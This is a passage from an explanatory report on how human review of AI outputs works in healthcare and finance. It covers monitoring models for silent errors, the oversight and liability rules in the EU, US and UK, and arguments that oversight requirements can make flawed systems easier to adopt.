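Reviewers see one file at a time, so they may not notice a mistake that the model makes occasionally in many kinds of work. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring models by capability, such as summarising or extracting information, instead of by task. Their example is a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. Each task has too few reports of missing information to attract attention. Together, the reports show that the model leaves things out when its input is too long, and the hospital can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

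The same approach could reveal numerical errors. Suppose a model uses an outdated laboratory value in 1 percent of its answers, and an update raises this to 2 percent. Auditors who check 300 answers in each of three tasks would expect three errors per task before the update and six after it. If the error rate hadn't changed, they would still find six or more errors in a given task about 8 percent of the time, so one task's results would be weak evidence. Across all three tasks, they would expect 18 errors instead of nine, and chance alone would produce 18 or more in only about one in 200 such audits.

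Pooling would hide a problem that affects only one task. Kellogg and colleagues expect very risky uses to still need their own monitoring and human oversight, and they haven't tested the proposal in a hospital.

They also suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and pass suspicious ones to people. The screen would need validation for each kind of error. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a model acting as judge rated 50.0 percent of clinical decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent by the physicians' standard. Judging harm is harder than checking the date of a blood test, but if a screen raised that many false alarms, human reviewers would soon have reason to ignore them.

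## What do laws and professional rules require of human oversight?

None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a hospital or bank to measure what share of a model's wrong numbers its reviewers catch. Several require a person to review the output, and a few require that review to be effective or meaningful. Some of the most detailed rules are only guidance or don't apply yet.

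| Rule | What it covers | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including consumer credit and many medical devices | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 (credit) and August 2028 (devices) |
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 22 | Automated decisions about people | In force since 2018 |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Software that advises US clinicians | Non-binding, but interprets a law in force |
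| Medicare Advantage rules and California's SB 1120 | US health insurers' coverage decisions | In force |
| US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2 | Banks' statistical models | Non-binding, and excludes generative AI |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Supervision at US brokerage firms | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Automated decisions about people | In force since February 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

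The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, requires these systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the hospital or bank to carry out, or do both. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

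Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about automation bias and still show it, as the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan probably did. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but the Act doesn't require a second person to check a dose or a credit score.

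The EU AI Act treats medical software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Device law generally requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a tool that recommends enoxaparin doses would probably be high-risk. The Act also lists emergency triage and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses.

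In lending, the high-risk category covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. It does not cover loans to companies, investment memos or company valuations. A model that misstates a company's debt by $5 million is therefore not high-risk under this heading, whatever the size of the loan.

The Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the draft includes mortgages and ordinary consumer loans but not share purchases. Under the draft, a company that markets a general-purpose chatbot for almost any task can't avoid the high-risk classification merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

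Some systems in a listed category are still exempt from Article 14, for example if they only prepare material for an assessment and a person then meaningfully reviews that material. A model that copies an applicant's income from payslips into a form might qualify. If it copied last year's income by mistake, the error would enter the file through a tool that Article 14 doesn't cover. A regulator could argue that the model doesn't qualify, because a wrong income can decide the loan and, as DLA Piper notes, an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. Systems that profile people can never use this exemption.

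None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028.

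Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a dosing tool in July 2028, it can keep selling that tool for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Language models change often, so many products would probably lose this exemption early, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid improving old products.

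The European Union also gave the Commission power to limit the oversight duties for medical devices where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could meet this duty with a course that doesn't make its pharmacists any better at finding an outdated creatinine result.

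### Credit scores under the GDPR

The delay to the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

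In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the system suggests. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score on a person whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with a low score.

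The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, it would have to explain a score it didn't understand, and the agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, wouldn't have to explain it.

The court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender whose loan officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off almost certainly does, but the answer is less clear if they refuse 60. SCHUFA used conventional statistics, but the same reasoning should apply to a score from a language model.

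Article 22 can also bring in the applicant, who has better information than the loan officer. An officer may find an income of €31,000 plausible, but the applicant knows that she now earns €38,000. In February 2025, the Court held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, which helps applicants check for such errors. But an applicant won't find the error if she never asks for an explanation, and she may see no reason to ask if she gets the loan at a slightly inflated rate.

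### Clinical software and insurers in the United States

A 2016 US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the FDA, which regulates drugs and devices, therefore divides decision support into device and non-device software. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet four conditions:

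1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions on 29 January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, explain in plain language how it works and how they validated it, and show the clinician any missing or unexpected values. For the enoxaparin patient, a good display would show the creatinine of 1.0 and its test date next to the clearance of 42.5, so that the pharmacist could find the error without opening another file.

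But the condition concerns what the software makes possible, and the pharmacist may never look at the date. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the condition. It doesn't specify what share of errors clinicians would have to find in these tests.

The FDA takes automation bias into account when users have little time to decide. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting, explains that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users can't properly consider other information. Software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is therefore subject to device regulation, while software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid it.

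Software that gives only one recommendation normally fails the third condition. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception could cover a tool that applies a drug label correctly, since the label often allows only one dose. It could also cover a tool that applies the label to the wrong blood test, because the recommendation would look just as definite.

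Rules for insurers focus on who makes the decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans, mostly for people over 65, that the US government pays for. Federal rules in force since 2024 require these plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The agency that runs Medicare said in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. If the algorithm predicts 14 days, someone still has to consider the patient's condition on day 14 before the plan can end coverage.

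California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make those decisions. Insurers must also periodically review how well the tool performs, which goes further than most of the other rules. These rules mainly protect patients from wrongful refusals, so a wrong number that leads an insurer to approve unsuitable care would trigger no extra review.

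### Banks and brokers in the United States

For 15 years, the main US guidance on errors in banks' models was a letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with two other bank regulators, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

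The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and simple spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't count. A language model that adds up a borrower's debts in a spreadsheet is therefore outside the guidance on both grounds. If it builds a complex valuation workbook, the workbook may well count as a model even though the language model is excluded, and the bank would then have reason to validate the workbook.

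Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. For tools outside its scope, the guidance leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. Regulators planned to ask the industry for information about generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), but had not yet done so in July.

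The exclusion is unfortunate because the guidance contains a good description of competent review, which it calls "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A junior analyst with four minutes to check a budget and no power to delay the deal would not meet that standard.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokerage firms, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law (Rule 3110). In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools bought from another company. Its 2026 oversight report suggests logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used, and having people regularly check for errors and bias. These suggestions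 create no new obligations, but a firm that ignored them might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

### The United Kingdom

UK regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. These duties work poorly for silent errors, because makers can only report incidents that somebody notices. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

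The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, said in the same month that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers accountable for their areas. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised this approach as "wait and see". It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must know about the AI their firms use.

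The Bank of England's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, have a broader scope than SR 26-2. They apply to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital, and they cover AI. Under the principles, those banks should also consider similar controls for complex rule-based calculations that matter to business decisions. The American guidance leaves out such calculations.

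The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance set no new requirements, and audit firms remain responsible for their opinions whatever tools they use. At the same time, the council reported that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without that measurement, a firm can't tell whether its auditors catch the tools' mistakes.

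### Does the review have to work?

The rules set three different standards. The FDA's fourth condition requires only that review be possible. The insurance rules require a qualified person to make or review the decision. EU and UK data protection rules go further and require real human involvement. Under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, a "token gesture" is not enough, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

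A reviewer can be meaningfully involved and still miss the error. A loan officer could spend 20 minutes on a file, have full authority to overrule the system, and approve a rate without noticing that it was based on last year's income. The AI Act's phrase "effectively overseen" is the wording most likely to require that oversight actually catch errors, but no regulator has yet had to enforce it.

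The effect of Article 14 depends largely on what evidence of compliance regulators will accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the article as a set of abilities, such as understanding what the system can do and interpreting its output correctly. A bank could document these abilities with training certificates and an override button. It could also plant errors in a sample of files and count how many its staff find. Article 14 mentions neither method, but the second would provide much better evidence.

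The rules cover measuring the software in more detail. The AI Act will require providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is. A hospital could therefore learn that a dosing tool is right 97 percent of the time, but not what happens to the other 3 percent of its answers. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened. The guidance doesn't cover language models, and even if it did, this comparison would miss many silent errors. For example, a company can repay a loan that it should never have received, so the comparison would not reveal the wrong ratio in its credit memo.

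Since July 2026, the AI Act has allowed more organisations, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as people's ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The European Union specified that this permission doesn't require them to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

In healthcare, Amoei and colleagues found the same gap in guidance from the World Health Organization and the FDA, which regularly asks for human oversight but seldom explains when people should step in or how a hospital would know that their review works. They want hospitals to obtain the right to test a tool, and access to its logs, before signing a contract. That may be the most practical way to get a detection rate while the law doesn't require one.

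### Who is liable?

In most legal systems, a clinician who approves a wrong dose can be liable for negligence, which courts usually judge by what a reasonable colleague would have done. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US licensing authorities, said in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

Silent errors make negligence hard to judge. The pharmacist could argue that 42.5 was a normal result for a woman of 80, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the pharmacist needed only one click to see the date of the blood test. Evidence that most pharmacists miss such errors might help the pharmacist's defense, but it would also count against a hospital that had relied on pharmacists to catch them.

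The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A reviewer who must approve 200 figures an hour is in that position, because the approvals carry the reviewer's name but the employer chose the workload and the software company chose what to display.

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against software companies. A new EU Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a patient who bled after a double dose of enoxaparin could use it. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as an investor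 overpaying because of a faulty valuation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

A borrower harmed by an unlawful automated decision can seek compensation under the GDPR, and after the SCHUFA ruling the credit agency may be liable as well as the lender. The AI Act doesn't provide for compensation, but it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the high-risk rules. A bank that uses a general chatbot to score applicants may also take on the legal duties of a provider, according to DLA Piper, so it can't assume that the chatbot's maker will be held responsible for the score.

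US brokerages and UK financial firms stay responsible to their regulators even if another company supplied the model. This gives them a reason to check for errors, but a weak one if nobody is likely to discover them.

### Do oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt?

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do reliably. The promise of review still makes a faulty system look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to reject or improve. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to be overseeing it.

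Green's argument about governments also applies to the FDA's fourth condition. Software can avoid the FDA's device rules partly because a clinician is able to check its recommendations. If clinicians rarely check them, most patients are protected by neither the device rules nor a clinician's review.

Under Green's proposal, which doesn't call for removing the reviewers, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system.

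Oversight can be worth having even if it misses most errors, provided that it isn't the only safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits this view, since it directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been applied. If a model gets 1 percent of doses wrong and pharmacists catch 40 percent of the errors, the share of wrong doses falls to 0.6 percent. Reviewers can also deal with complaints and unusual cases. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County declined to follow many wrong scores without knowing that the system had a fault.

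This is a good argument for keeping reviewers, but it doesn't address Green's point about adoption. Suppose pharmacists working without the model got 0.3 percent of doses wrong, and the hospital bought the model only because it expected pharmacists to catch nearly all of the model's errors. Their review would still remove 40 percent of those errors, but twice as many patients would get a wrong dose as before. Under Green's proposal, the hospital would have to measure what share of the model's errors pharmacists catch before buying it.
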